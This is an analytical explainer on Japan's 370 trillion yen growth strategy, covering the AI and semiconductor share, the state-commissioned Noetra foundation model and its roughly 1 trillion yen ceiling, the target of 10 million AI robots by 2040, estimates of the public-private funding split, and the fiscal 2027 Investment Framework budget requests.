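Descriptions of AI's share as "nearly a third" are most likely based on the 101.6 trillion yen figure, which reporters picked out when the government published the list in June. *Takaichi unveils US$2.3 trillion spending plan*, a Bloomberg report in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, described it as money "earmarked" for AI and chips. Yu (2026) called it an "AI chip push" in the headline of a trade press article, *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion*.

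Both descriptions can mislead. The figure is a projection that includes private investment, but "earmarked" suggests that someone has set the money aside. A third of the 101.6 trillion yen is not for chips, and many of the chips are not for AI, so "AI chip push" is too narrow. The Star does explain further down that most of the money is for semiconductors and vertical AI.

Dropping the word "chips" and rounding 27% up would turn that share into "nearly a third" for AI. But 27% is closer to a quarter than to a third. A third of 370 trillion yen would be about 123 trillion, nearly 22 trillion more than the government's figure for AI and chips combined.

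A writer could also get to about a third by adding data centres to AI and semiconductors. Together they come to 134.3 trillion yen, which is 34% of the sum of the published lines. Counting only half of the data-centre line gives 32% of the official total. "About a third" is therefore defensible for AI, semiconductors and data centres together, but not for AI alone. The quickest check is to look for the yen amount beside the percentage. If it is 101.6 trillion, it would be accurate to say that the government expects about 27% of the investment to go into AI and semiconductors, with two-thirds of that share going into semiconductors.

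## Separating out the money for the AI model and the robots

The AI model in the ZeroHedge headline has a reported budget of up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years, about 0.3% of the 370 trillion yen. The 10 million robots have a target date but no overall budget. The government expects companies and public bodies to buy them, and its main strategy documents do not estimate the cost.

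The AI model is a METI research project, while the robot target comes from the AI Robotics Strategy, a plan that several ministries share.

### What the state is buying from Noetra

On 30 June, METI announced 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion) for a foundation model, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* (2026). A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that other developers adapt to their own needs. This one will start with language, then add images, video and sound, and finally information about physical space and the properties of objects.

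Noetra shares the work with AIST, a state research institute. According to the project summary, NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, Noetra is responsible for building and supplying the model, while AIST leads research on theory and model design with institutes in Japan and abroad. The official list of winners, NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」実施予定先一覧*, has a single project with two participants, so Noetra and AIST presumably share the announced money. MLex's *Japan launches advanced AI model project for physical AI* (2026) refers to two research teams, which could suggest two separate grants. The project papers do not give the split between Noetra and AIST.

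The AI Robot Association is building a robot foundation model under a separate NEDO project from Noetra's, and the government expects a test version around June 2027. Noetra's model will not control robots by itself, but developers could later use it to improve robot models, for example through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one. A budget figure for "Japan's robot AI" could therefore refer to either project.

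NEDO is commissioning research with this money, though English-language reports call it aid or investment. It pays for the work and will own the intellectual property from Noetra's part, so that companies across Japan can use the model. NEDO's basic plan for the project, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, gives two main reasons for this arrangement. The processors cost more than a single Japanese company could easily afford, and demand for a Japanese general-purpose model depends partly on events outside Japan, such as foreign export controls.

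### Why 1 trillion yen is a ceiling

The five-year total comes from press reports. The Manila Times (2026) gave it as up to 1 trillion yen, depending on results. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*, wrote that Japan was "committing" up to that amount, with 387.3 billion yen in fiscal 2026 and the rest tied to progress.

NEDO has not committed to a five-year total for the project. Its call for proposals, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), gives no such figure and asks applicants to suggest provisional amounts for fiscal 2027 to 2030. The project runs until March 2031, but the first contract covers only the period to March 2028. NEDO can change the budget or stop the work if government policy changes or a yearly review goes badly. It can also increase the budget, so the reported ceiling is not a fixed limit.

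The call capped a proposal's fiscal 2026 budget at 383.4 billion yen, 3.9 billion less than the 387.3 billion METI announced. One figure could be a misprint of the other. Another guess is that the difference covers NEDO's own costs, since it plans to commission separate surveys of technology, policy and markets. The gap is too small to matter for most purposes, and 387.3 billion yen is the better figure to quote for the announcement.

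If the state spends the full 1 trillion yen, fiscal 2026 will account for 39% of it, leaving 612.7 billion for the following four years, or about 153 billion a year. A budget request of 150 billion yen for fiscal 2027 would therefore be 61% below the fiscal 2026 amount but in line with the original plan.

#### What the yearly reviews judge

A committee of outside experts will review the project every fiscal year, starting with fiscal 2026. It will test the performance of the models that Noetra releases to Japanese developers and consider how the technology has advanced in Japan and abroad. It can then revise the goals and will decide whether the project should continue.

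NEDO expects to use established tests of general knowledge, logical reasoning and reasoning across several kinds of data. The basic plan sets no pass mark because NEDO considers tests of multimodal models too unsettled. NEDO will instead update the measures every year with a governing board that METI runs. This makes sense in a field where a good score can be out of date within months. It also makes the reviews hard to judge from outside, because the experts could lower a goal that Noetra was going to miss.

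NEDO chose the winner using broader criteria, which covered the applicants' experience of building models from scratch, their plans for data and computing, their protection against technology leaks, and how they would get other companies to use the model. Applicants had to bid for the whole project, so a company with a good idea for one part could not apply alone.

#### Which budget pays

The call for proposals refers only to the government budget and does not name an account. Its conditions suggest that the money comes from funds for decarbonisation, which the Japanese government calls green transformation, or GX. Participants must help to reduce Japan's carbon dioxide emissions, set a target for the project's effect on emissions and, in most cases, report their own emissions.

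These conditions would be unusual for an ordinary AI grant. NEDO argues that Japan has little energy of its own and so needs AI that uses less power. If Japanese companies build on foreign models, foreign developers will largely decide how efficient those models are.

The GX link is strong evidence but not proof. Readers can check it in METI's budget tables by searching for the project's full Japanese name, 「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」. A search of the general budget alone could miss the project, because it may be listed in the special accounts, which the government keeps separate.

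### Whether the physical AI line includes the grant

The 10.5 trillion yen line for physical AI almost certainly includes part of Noetra's money. The Cabinet Office counts research on physical AI models as investment under this line, and the roadmap lists the domestic multimodal model among its support measures. But the line excludes data centres, and computing is probably one of Noetra's largest costs.

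Noetra plans to build a computing site with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, cites a Nikkei report that the Japanese government will pay for the chips and that the computing site will be in Sakai. If so, the chips and the building probably belong to the line for cloud services, data centres and batteries.

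The 1 trillion yen equals 9.5% of the physical AI line, but it would be wrong to say that the model takes a tenth of that money. If 60% of the 1 trillion went on the computing site, for example, the other 400 billion yen would be 3.8% of the line. The 60% is an assumption, because the project papers do not divide the budget between computing and research.

In either case, the grant should already be somewhere in the 370 trillion yen, so adding it on top would count it twice.

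### Where the model project stands

Noetra began full-scale research in July 2026 with money from 44 companies and organisations. Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are the core members. NEC's announcement lists 42 participants, including the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, Japan's three largest banks, Hitachi, Nippon Steel and the AI company Sakana AI. Another AI company, Preferred Networks (2026), has invested in Noetra and joined the development work. The chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, left SoftBank to run Noetra (Stan, 2026, *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*).

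The July announcement does not give the total amount these 44 investors put in. Some may have bought very small stakes, so the number of investors is a poor guide to the total. Without that figure, nobody outside the project can work out how much private money there is for each yen from the state.

The main dates come from NEDO's plan and Noetra's July announcement:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
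| By March 2027 | First language and reasoning model; first yearly review |
| April 2027 | Construction of the computing site begins |
| March 2028 | First NEDO contract ends |
| June 2028 | Computing site opens |
| March 2029 | Interim goal: a model that understands text, images, video and sound, and can produce training data for other models |
| March 2031 | Final goal: a model that also reasons about physical space |

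As of early December 2026, the first model was not yet due. At a briefing in February, METI and NEDO described the first step as matching the basic performance of the open models that Japanese companies already use, so the model could succeed without beating the best American ones.

The schedule is tightest in 2028. Noetra will rely on computing from existing Japanese providers until the new site opens. The first contract ends three months before the opening, so NEDO will have to decide whether to extend it before seeing any model trained at the new site. Once the site opens, Noetra will have about nine months to use it before the interim goal is due.

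NEDO planned to sign the first contract in late August 2026. No figure is readily available for what NEDO has paid since then, or for the project's share of METI's fiscal 2027 budget request. The 387.3 billion yen is therefore best described as money announced for fiscal 2026, not money that Noetra has received.

### What the 10 million robots are

The revision of the strategy dated 27 May added a target of about 10 million AI robots in Japan by 2040, or roughly one for every 12 people. The March version, the Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略*, included only the aim of putting robots to work ahead of other countries. METI's *AIロボティクス戦略とロードマップについて* (2026) shows that the strategy covered 16 fields in April. The May revision added medical care and a combined field of restaurants and food manufacturing.

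According to Japan's Cabinet, the strategy focuses on robots that can do several kinds of work and adapt to their surroundings. They may have two legs, four legs or wheels, and some will have arms. The strategy does not directly cover self-driving cars or drones. Ordinary factory arms that repeat one programmed movement do not fit the description either, so existing industrial robots are a poor baseline for measuring progress.

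The target of 10 million robots by 2040 can be read in two ways. Ticong (2026), in *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040*, took it to mean robots in use at the same time, as most English reports did. In the Japanese text, the government commits to *introducing* robots on a scale of 10 million, which could also mean the total installed over the years, including machines that had broken down or been replaced by 2040. The difference is large. If robots lasted seven years, a user would need to buy at least two to keep one working from 2030 to 2040.

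Early purchases will probably be for fairly simple work. The ministries chose eight initial tasks: indoor inspection, outdoor inspection, indoor transport, outdoor transport, cleaning, loading and unloading goods, handling objects, and a group that includes welding and painting. Work that needs finger dexterity comes later, from around 2030, according to the Cabinet's overview. Much of the target therefore depends on how quickly robots become useful and cheap in the 2030s. The government has said it will revise the plan if necessary.

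### What the robots would cost and who would buy them

Dividing the 10.5 trillion yen for physical AI by 10 million robots gives 1.05 million yen, or about $6,500, per robot. This is a check of scale, not the price of a robot, because the 10.5 trillion yen also has to cover research and factories, some of which would make robots for export.

If the physical AI line covered the purchase of all 10 million robots, they would have to average less than 1.05 million yen each to leave money for anything else. The table shows what different average prices would mean, using assumed prices, not forecasts.

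| Average price per robot | Cost of 10 million robots | Compared with the physical AI line |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 yen | 5 trillion yen | About half |
| 1.05 million yen | 10.5 trillion yen | The whole line |
| 3 million yen | 30 trillion yen | Nearly three times |
| 5 million yen | 50 trillion yen | Nearly five times |

At 3 million yen each, the robots alone would cost far more than the government expects companies and the state to invest in physical AI. Many of the robots could be small, cheap machines for cleaning or carrying. Other lines, such as those for warehouses and food machinery, may include some robots. Or the two figures may not match, since officials based the robot target on potential demand in each field and estimated the investment separately. Without an official price, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right, so the 10.5 trillion yen should not be reported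 as the cost of 10 million robots.

Most buyers would be businesses such as factories, warehouses, shops, hotels and care homes. The state would also buy robots for disaster response, construction, defence and research, partly to give manufacturers steady orders. Fire services will test robots before wider use, and the government is considering larger defence purchases after trials by the Self-Defense Forces.

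The strategy includes help for buyers but no general subsidy at a fixed rate. The Cabinet Secretariat's list of measures, *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*, mentions subsidies for developing or buying robots that collect training data, through GENIAC, a METI and NEDO programme. It also offers support for factories that mass-produce robots and key parts. The ministries plan to reduce the risk for large buyers that promise repeated orders, but they give no amounts for this. They also intend to link support to safety certification, so a cheap robot that fails to qualify might get none.

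The public cost of the robots could therefore end up much smaller or much larger than that of the model. For example, if the state paid a third of the price of 10 million robots at 1 million yen each, it would spend about 3.3 trillion yen, more than three times Noetra's reported ceiling. The strategy includes no such subsidy. If a headline gives the public cost of the robot plan as $6 billion, that figure is the ceiling for the AI model.

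## Separating public money from private investment

The government has not said how much of the 370 trillion yen would be public money. It has published one figure for each product that combines public and private money, and no breakdown had appeared in press reports by early December 2026. Two earlier industrial programmes suggest a public share of roughly 50 to 75 trillion yen (about $310 billion to $470 billion), or 13% to 20% of the total. This range is illustrative, and the real share could fall well outside it.

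### What the government has and has not published

In the Cabinet Office's June 2026 table, only the amount for naval vessels, which includes defence procurement, is clearly a budget figure. Every other amount combines what companies and the state would spend.

Public and private money can be partly separated for shipbuilding. According to 楊, the government planned a ten-year fund of about 350 billion yen as part of about 1 trillion yen in public and private investment. The larger amount matches the table's 1.0 trillion yen for next-generation ships up to fiscal 2034. However, 楊's account is second-hand, and the table does not mention the fund.

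Officials almost certainly have provisional figures for public spending on other products too, because they would have needed at least a rough idea of that spending to make their "mechanical" assumptions about the state's involvement.

The business magazine FACTA reported in *金融市場を揺さぶる370兆円の成長戦略* (2026) that the government withheld its actual spending estimate because it feared investors would worry about fiscal discipline and push up long-term interest rates. FACTA presented this as hearsay and named no source. There is no sign of an official reply.

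The Cabinet Office wrote in its June projection that it could not yet specify the spending because the timing and content of the investments were undecided. It had also not settled which items the state would finance separately. It repeated this on 30 July, nine days after the Cabinet adopted the strategy.

Both accounts could be true. Officials may have had numbers too rough to publish and also been glad not to alarm the bond market. But working estimates are not evidence of why officials withheld them, so the claim about motive is best attributed to FACTA rather than stated as fact.

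The next chance for a breakdown of public and private money is the action plan due by the end of 2026, for which Takaichi has promised firmer amounts for each. Any public share in the plan would apply to the 370 trillion yen only if it covered the same 62 products over the same 15 years, and that share may cover only the plan's 28 priority items over five years.

### Why "10 trillion yen a year" is not the public part

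The number most often mistaken for the public part is 10 trillion yen a year, which comes from the government's projection of the economy and its debt. The Bloomberg report in The Star used it to suggest that public contributions could be "a little less than half" of the total. That estimate is high even if the number did measure public contributions, because 10 trillion yen a year adds up to 140 trillion yen over the 14 years from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2040, or 38% of 370 trillion.

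The Cabinet Office did not know what the spending would be, so it assumed 10 trillion yen, half for government purchases and half for subsidies that make investment cheaper for companies. According to the minutes, Takaichi told the June meeting that the 10 trillion yen was an example used in a trial calculation, not a budget ceiling.

The 10 trillion also covers different spending from the 370 trillion:

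- It includes regular measures that the government used to fund through supplementary budgets, the extra budgets passed during the year, and now wants to put in the main budget. Some of this is existing spending in a new place, and it need not have anything to do with the 62 products.
- It leaves out spending on fields that are especially important to economic security, which the government plans to finance and manage separately.
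- It starts in fiscal 2027, a year later than the 370 trillion.
- It is in constant prices. With inflation at 2% a year, 10 trillion yen a year in fiscal 2026 prices would come to about 163 trillion yen in cash by fiscal 2040.

A simple formula shows how much the first two points matter:

Public part from fiscal 2027 = 14 × (10 − spending outside the 62 products + separately financed spending on them)

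The amounts in brackets are in trillions of yen a year. If 7 trillion of the 10 is for other things and the separate financing provides 1 trillion, the public part would be 56 trillion yen. If only 4 trillion is for other things and the separate financing provides 3 trillion, it would be 126 trillion. These inputs are invented, but both cases are consistent with the government's 10 trillion.

In *高市政権３７０兆円「成長戦略」* (しんぶん赤旗, 2026), an article in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, a critic on the party's policy committee calculated that if the state paid half of the total, it would have to spend more than 10 trillion yen extra a year. The arithmetic is right, since half of 370 trillion yen over 15 years is 12.3 trillion a year. But he assumed the half share, and he too notes that the government has given no breakdown.

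### What earlier programmes would imply

Earlier government programmes offer another way to estimate the public share. The decarbonisation programme, known as GX, aims for more than 150 trillion yen of investment over ten years, a figure Japan.co.jp also gives. The state's share is about 20 trillion yen. A later programme for AI and semiconductors aims for more than 50 trillion yen of total investment, including at least 10 trillion yen of public support.

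The table applies these ratios to the 370 trillion yen and adds the shipbuilding fund for comparison. Amounts are in trillions of yen.

| Programme | Public money | Total investment | Public share | Private yen per public yen | Public part if applied to 370 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decarbonisation (GX) | 20 | 150 | 13% | 6.5 | 49 |
| AI and semiconductors | 10 | 50 | 20% | 4.0 | 74 |
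| Shipbuilding fund | 0.35 | 1.0 | 35% | 1.9 | 130 |

The government may use the first two programmes as models. Ryosei Akazawa, the METI minister, told the June meeting that a new investment scheme for fields important to economic security would follow those for GX and for AI and chips. He did not say that it would have the same ratio of public to private money.

The ratios are also planned figures. The government largely controls the public amount, but the total depends on how much companies decide to invest. If the state spent its 20 trillion yen on GX but total investment reached only 100 trillion, the public share would be 20%. The table uses the headline commitments, so it is worth checking the public amounts against the latest budget papers before quoting the ratios.

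For AI and chips, the 10 trillion yen of public support runs to fiscal 2030, but the 50 trillion yen is a ten-year total, so any support after fiscal 2030 would raise the public share. The 10 trillion yen also includes financial support such as equity stakes and loan guarantees, so counting only grants would give a lower share. The state may recover its equity investments at a profit, and a guarantee costs it nothing unless the borrower fails to repay.

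The biggest difficulty with applying either ratio is that the state's usual share of spending varies widely between products. At the GX ratio, the state would put about 3.3 trillion yen into games by fiscal 2033, and at the AI and chip ratio 4.9 trillion. Either sum would be unusually large for an industry in which companies normally pay for their own development. For naval vessels, a state share of 20% would be far too low, because the state is the main customer.

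Much of the total is for products that companies already sell. In *経済財政諮問会議（2026年7月21日）解説* (永濱, 2026), the economist Toshihiro Nagahama reports that the government classes 37 of the 62 products as in commercial use or mass production, 20 as in demonstration and five as in research. The 37 include semiconductors, vertical AI, games, biopharmaceuticals and data centres, which together account for 169.1 trillion yen, or 43% of the sum of the published lines. States usually pay a smaller share of investment at the commercial stage than in research, which suggests a low public share overall. Chip factories are an exception, because governments compete to attract them.

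The earlier totals of 150 trillion and 50 trillion yen can't be added to the new 370 trillion to get a "570 trillion yen plan". The new figure also covers chip factories, hydrogen and offshore wind, so the sum would probably count at least some investment twice.

### What the earlier programmes have achieved

Japan's government has set aside about 7.2 trillion yen for semiconductors and AI since 2021, and the chipmaker Rapidus has received roughly 2.6 trillion yen in public support, according to The Star. If all of that support came from the 7.2 trillion, Rapidus accounts for more than a third of it.

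Of the two best-known chip projects, TSMC's first factory in Kumamoto is further along and has been making chips since late 2024. Rapidus produced its first prototype transistors in 2025 but does not plan mass production until 2027, so it is too early to say whether it can make advanced chips at a price customers will pay.

For GX, no total for completed private investment is readily available to compare with the 150 trillion yen goal. Such a total would be more useful than the amount the state has budgeted, because a ministry can spend its whole budget without companies investing as much as it hoped.

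The figures for the whole economy are not encouraging, but they cannot show what either programme achieved, because investment might have been even lower without the programmes. In April 2026 the Cabinet Secretariat described domestic spending on equipment and research as flat in real terms. It put the value produced per unit of capital in 2023 at 0.18 in Japan, 0.24 in Germany and 0.31 in the United States.

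Under Shinzo Abe, prime minister for most of the 2010s, the government's growth strategies set performance targets for each group of policies, and officials reviewed them regularly. Yet the economy's potential growth rate, the pace it can sustain without overheating, is still only about 0.5% to 0.7%, roughly the average of the 2000s. *骨太方針のポイント①* (神田 and 秋元, 2026), a report from the Daiwa Institute of Research, attributes part of the problem to the lack of systematic evaluation of the targets and the vague link between meeting a target and raising growth.

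### How much companies would have invested anyway

Even an official split between public and private money would not show how much of the private investment depends on the strategy. The total rests partly on what companies told ministries they planned or expected to invest. Without support, some of those investments would still go ahead as planned, and others would be made later or in another country.

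Games are probably the clearest case of investment that does not depend on the state. Companies such as Nintendo and Sony have to develop new games and consoles to stay in business, whether or not Japan has a growth strategy. Public support could help smaller studios find staff or sell abroad, and Takaichi wants content exports to reach 20 trillion yen a year by 2033. But most of the 24.5 trillion yen forecast for games probably does not depend on that support.

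The 5 trillion yen that Kioxia and its partner plan to invest by 2032 is a harder case, because demand for Kioxia's memory chips is strong. Yutaka Matsuo told the June meeting that AI had made Kioxia the most valuable listed company in Japan. Kioxia has good reasons to expand without help, although subsidies might lead it to build sooner or in Japan.

Suppose the state paid 1 trillion of the 5 trillion yen, and Kioxia and its partner would have invested 3.5 trillion in Japan without support. They would then pay 4 trillion themselves, only 0.5 trillion more than otherwise. Each public yen would appear to have attracted 4 yen of private investment, but would have added only half a yen. These amounts are invented, and Kioxia's actual support may be quite different.

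Rapidus, at the other extreme, is a new company trying to enter one of the world's most expensive industries. It would probably not exist on anything like its present scale without state support, so nearly all of its investment is additional. That makes the public money more effective in this narrow sense, but it doesn't make Rapidus a good investment. Private investors may have stayed away because the risk was too high.

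By the same calculation, if 60 trillion yen of the whole strategy's 370 trillion is public, as assumed in the table, the remaining 310 trillion is private investment. The 60 trillion is a round number between the amounts that the GX and AI ratios would give.

| Private investment that would happen anyway | Private investment added by the strategy | Added private yen per public yen |
|---|---|---|
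| 25% | 233 trillion yen | 3.9 |
| 50% | 155 trillion yen | 2.6 |
| 75% | 78 trillion yen | 1.3 |
| 90% | 31 trillion yen | 0.5 |

If more than about 81% of the private investment would happen anyway, each public yen adds less than one private yen. The total would be 370 trillion yen in every row, so reaching it would not prove that the strategy worked.

Research on subsidies elsewhere suggests that their effect depends on the size of the company receiving them. *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin, Overman and colleagues, 2019) examined a British programme that subsidised investment in poorer areas. European Union rules decided which areas qualified, and the economists used changes in those rules to separate the effect of the subsidies from that of local economic conditions. Raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment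 by about 10%. The whole effect came from small firms, while large companies took the money without expanding.

This is a reason for caution in Japan, where many of the likely recipients are large. But the British programme mostly supported ordinary businesses, whereas several countries may be bidding for the same chip factory. A subsidy that has no effect on how much a multinational invests worldwide could still determine where it builds. A factory built in Japan because of a subsidy would add to a total meant to count investment there.

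The government's model result of 410 trillion yen does not answer the question either, because it assumes that the strategy succeeds.

### The case for predictable support

The government accepts that companies decide what to invest. It argues that they have held back because they could not predict markets, technology, demand or policy, and that the state can remove some of this uncertainty. Support has often come through supplementary budgets, which companies cannot count on from one year to the next, so it does little to reassure a company planning a factory that will take four years to build.

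In November 2025, Takaichi asked ministers to consider multi-year budget commitments, according to a Cabinet Secretariat summary. The result is the Investment Framework, a budget category for growth investment planned to start in fiscal 2027. Ministries will be able to request what they need without a preset ceiling, and funding will normally follow a multi-year plan. Takaichi also wants to relax the rule that generally limits public funds' budgets to three years.

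Business leaders broadly support this. Keidanren head Yoshinobu Tsutsui told the June meeting that the roadmaps would make private investment more predictable. Nippon Steel chairman Eiji Hashimoto said investment decisions were getting harder and asked the state to lead at least the early stages of projects too risky for companies. Both speak for businesses that could benefit. Hashimoto also called competition from China the biggest challenge for steel and cars, where he expected little growth in demand. Subsidies cannot easily solve that problem, and he asked for trade measures against cheap exports.

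The Daiwa economists doubt the government's growth forecasts but agree that Japan has invested too little. They estimate that companies have about 290 trillion yen less capital than would maximise their profits. Japanese equipment was on average 14.1 years old in 2023, compared with 12.5 years in the other G7 countries. If companies are passing up profitable investments on that scale, a modest reduction in risk could lead them to invest much more.

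Noriko Endo drew a different conclusion from the fact that the state cannot make companies invest. She told the June meeting that the government should only set good rules, including through labour law and deregulation, and let stronger companies replace weaker ones. Self-driving cars may illustrate her point. Another council member, Sumiko Takeuchi, said that rules and institutions were a bigger obstacle to self-driving than the engineering, and that the technology would be useless unless they changed. A subsidy for self-driving cars would achieve little if companies could not get permission to run them.

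Endo still wanted the state to play some role. At the same meeting she called for a plan to build secure data centres in Japan, powered mainly by nuclear energy. Her disagreement with the government is therefore partly about which investments need state involvement. The case for predictable support is strongest where a company wants to invest but faces a risk that the state controls, such as a change in policy or public purchasing. It is much weaker where the company expects a poor return, and Japan's low capital productivity suggests that this is common there.

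Harumi Taguchi, an economist at S&P Global Market Intelligence, doubted that the plan could be predictable because, she told Bloomberg, nobody could foresee economic conditions over so long a period. She also found it hard to imagine the plan spurring private investment. Nagahama, who supports the framework, warned that companies would lose the certainty it was supposed to give them if budget officials discouraged ministries from asking for money or attached the usual restrictions.

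### When the state should stop paying

Long commitments make support more predictable, but they also make it harder to end support for a failing project, which is why Miku Hirano asked for exit rules. She cited Harvard research showing that about three-quarters of start-up investments do not return their capital, while 10% to 20% produce most of the gains. Venture capitalists succeed because they expect many failures, put more money into the winners and give up early on the rest.

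For investments meant to protect supplies, Hirano would instead look at how far they reduce the risk of a shortage and how much of the product Japan can make itself. She would also vary the timing of reviews. Vertical AI should show results within a few years, but chips and robots need longer because factories and machines take time to build.

At the July meeting, Nagahama cited the Cool Japan Fund as a warning of what can happen when the state provides money without clear discipline or a way to exit. The public-private fund, which promotes Japanese culture and products abroad, has built up large losses. Nagahama recommended looking at the US CHIPS Act, which ties payments to milestones and can require companies to return money. He also pointed to France, which tracks its France 2030 investment plan with 16 indicators.

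Like Hirano, Nagahama expects some of the 62 products to disappoint and does not regard that as a failure of the strategy. He thinks the government should manage them as a portfolio and move money towards those that are doing well. Yoshiki Shinke, an economist at the same institute, writes in *戦略17分野の官民370兆円投資とは？* (新家, 2026) that this is necessary because technology and competition change so fast in areas such as AI and space that a field that is promising today may not keep its advantage.

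The government has adopted part of this approach. The summary of the July strategy promises a portfolio and says officials will flexibly review measures that attract little investment. It does not say what level of investment is too low or who would decide. Without a threshold set in advance, a ministry can always argue that its project needs another year.

Exit rules need not make support unpredictable if companies know the conditions before they invest. The shipbuilding fund is one possible model. It is meant to last ten years, with money for the first three and then a review against its targets. A shipbuilder could plan around those terms much more easily than around a promise of ten years' support that a later government might withdraw without warning.

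The forthcoming action plan will contain real exit rules if it sets a measurable target for each product and a date for checking it, and names a body with the power to stop the funding. The target should measure investment that would not have happened without the subsidy, because a company subsidized for a factory it was going to build anyway could still count that factory toward a target based on total investment.

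## Tracing how the government will pay its part

The government plans to pay its part of the 370 trillion yen in two ways. The main one is the Investment Framework, which has no revenue of its own and draws on taxes and ordinary government bonds. For fields vital to economic security, the government plans a special account that would borrow through bridge bonds and repay them with profits from the Bank of Japan's sales of share funds.

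Both start in fiscal 2027, so neither had paid for anything by early December 2026. Ministries have asked for 14.2 trillion yen (about $88 billion) under the Framework for its first year. The draft budget due in late December will show how much the finance ministry has accepted. When the government named the revenue for the special account in early November, it had not decided the account's size.

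### How the Investment Framework works

Japanese ministries normally submit their budget requests for the next fiscal year by the end of August, within limits that the Cabinet sets in the summer. The finance ministry examines the requests in the autumn, the Cabinet approves a draft budget in late December, and the Diet votes on it in time for the new fiscal year in April. Requests under the Framework follow the same calendar but have no ceiling, and their funding normally follows a multi-year plan. Under the Basic Policy of 21 July, ministries can also list a project without an amount and settle the cost in the autumn. The government then sets the year's total bond issuance at a level that still lets the debt-to-GDP ratio fall.

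The three-year limit that Takaichi wants to relax applies to funds, which hold money that ministries place with agencies or other bodies to spend over several years. The Cabinet has promised to rewrite the rule in time for the fiscal 2027 budget. In return, officials would check at set intervals whether each project is making progress. The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, also wants a system for returning money that has gone unused for a long time.

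Ministries no longer face a ceiling on their budget requests, but the final budget is still limited. Takaichi said on 30 July that nothing was left that deserved to be called a ceiling, according to the Cabinet's record of her remarks. Katayama told reporters in September that the goal of a falling debt ratio somewhat constrains the size of the budget.

In *骨太方針 2026 に向けた予習*, a guide to the policy, economist Takuya Hoshino (2026) of Nagahama's institute expected the Framework to work without new taxes or spending cuts. The government would estimate how much it can spend while the debt ratio still falls, and the Framework would draw on that amount. Other policies can draw on it too, so using part of it to cut the consumption tax would leave less for investment.

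This makes the Framework less predictable than its multi-year plans suggest. In a Cabinet paper of 25 June, Katayama wrote that the government would review bond issuance from fiscal 2028 onwards as growth and interest rates change. Funding for a ten-year plan could therefore become tight in its third year. Companies can rely most on money that is already in a fund or that the state has promised in a multi-year contract, because the rest depends on later budgets.

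Not every project in the 17 fields will qualify for the Framework. The draft action plan of 6 November reserves it mainly for projects that are too risky for companies alone and hard to support through ordinary budgets, 日本時事新聞 reported. Projects should also have a clear route to profit or greater economic security, or be expected to raise potential growth substantially. The Framework also covers a separate regional strategy, which funds industrial clusters and the roads, ports and other infrastructure around them.

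### What ministries asked for

Katayama announced the totals on 4 September, and they appear in 財務省's *片山財務大臣兼内閣府特命担当大臣閣議後記者会見の概要(令和8年9月4日(金曜日))* (2026), the finance ministry's record of her press conference.

| Request for fiscal 2027 | Trillion yen | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| General account, all spending | 143.1 | $889 billion |
| Framework requests within the general account | 12.2 | $76 billion |
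| Framework requests for decarbonisation, AI and chips in the energy special account | about 2.0 | $12 billion |
| Framework, both accounts | 14.2 | $88 billion |

The 2.0 trillion yen is the difference between the two Framework totals that Katayama gave. She did not say how much of it was for decarbonisation and how much was for AI and chips, so it is not the amount requested for AI.

The 143.1 trillion yen in requests is a record, but Katayama denied that requests had jumped. She compared the total with the initial budget for fiscal 2026 plus the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, which together came to about 141 trillion yen. On that basis, requests rose by about 2.5 trillion yen, or less than 2%. Her comparison makes sense because ministries now have to put regular programmes in the initial budget. It will look much less convincing if a large supplementary budget still follows in fiscal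 2027.

The same comparison shows that most of the Framework is probably not new money. The 12.2 trillion yen in the general account is almost five times the 2.5 trillion yen increase, so most of it must replace earlier spending or be offset by smaller requests elsewhere. The true increase could be larger, since ministries listed some items without amounts, including parts of defence and disaster resilience.

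The 14.2 trillion yen request is also an unreliable measure of the public share of the strategy. It equals 57% of the strategy's average annual spending, which is 24.7 trillion yen out of a total of 370 trillion. But the request includes regional projects and other measures outside the 62 products, and the finance ministry may not accept all of it.

Keio University economist Takero Doi (2026) headlined his article *盛れ！とばかりに各省が予算要求した｢強く豊かな日本｣投資枠*, suggesting that ministries had asked for money as if told to pile it on. He warned that the government would lose face if people came to see the Framework as waste. Some padding is likely under these rules, because a ministry that asks for too little risks losing money to one that asks for more.

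### What the finance ministry wants to see

The finance ministry published its approach to screening the Framework on the day Katayama announced the requests. It will examine how much each measure adds to growth and private investment, and will discuss value for money with the ministry concerned. Measures should also raise the economy's capacity to produce and earn, and suit current economic conditions. Katayama's June paper said growth should come from returns that justify the investment.

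Katayama also promised to look for overlapping programmes, merge some of them and set clearer priorities. None of the conditions she described includes a figure, such as a minimum amount of private investment for each public yen, so budget officials could apply them strictly or loosely.

Nagahama worries that they will apply them in the old way. The Framework would then go back to being an ordinary category for budget requests under a new name, he told the June meeting, according to the Cabinet's minutes. He asked ministers to change how budget officials think.

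Takuji Aida, chief economist for Japan at Crédit Agricole Securities, was more worried that the government would issue too few bonds to fund the Framework. He told the same meeting that this would leave Japan behind its competitors and make people poorer. He thought the government's projections left room for far more than 10 trillion yen a year in extra spending.

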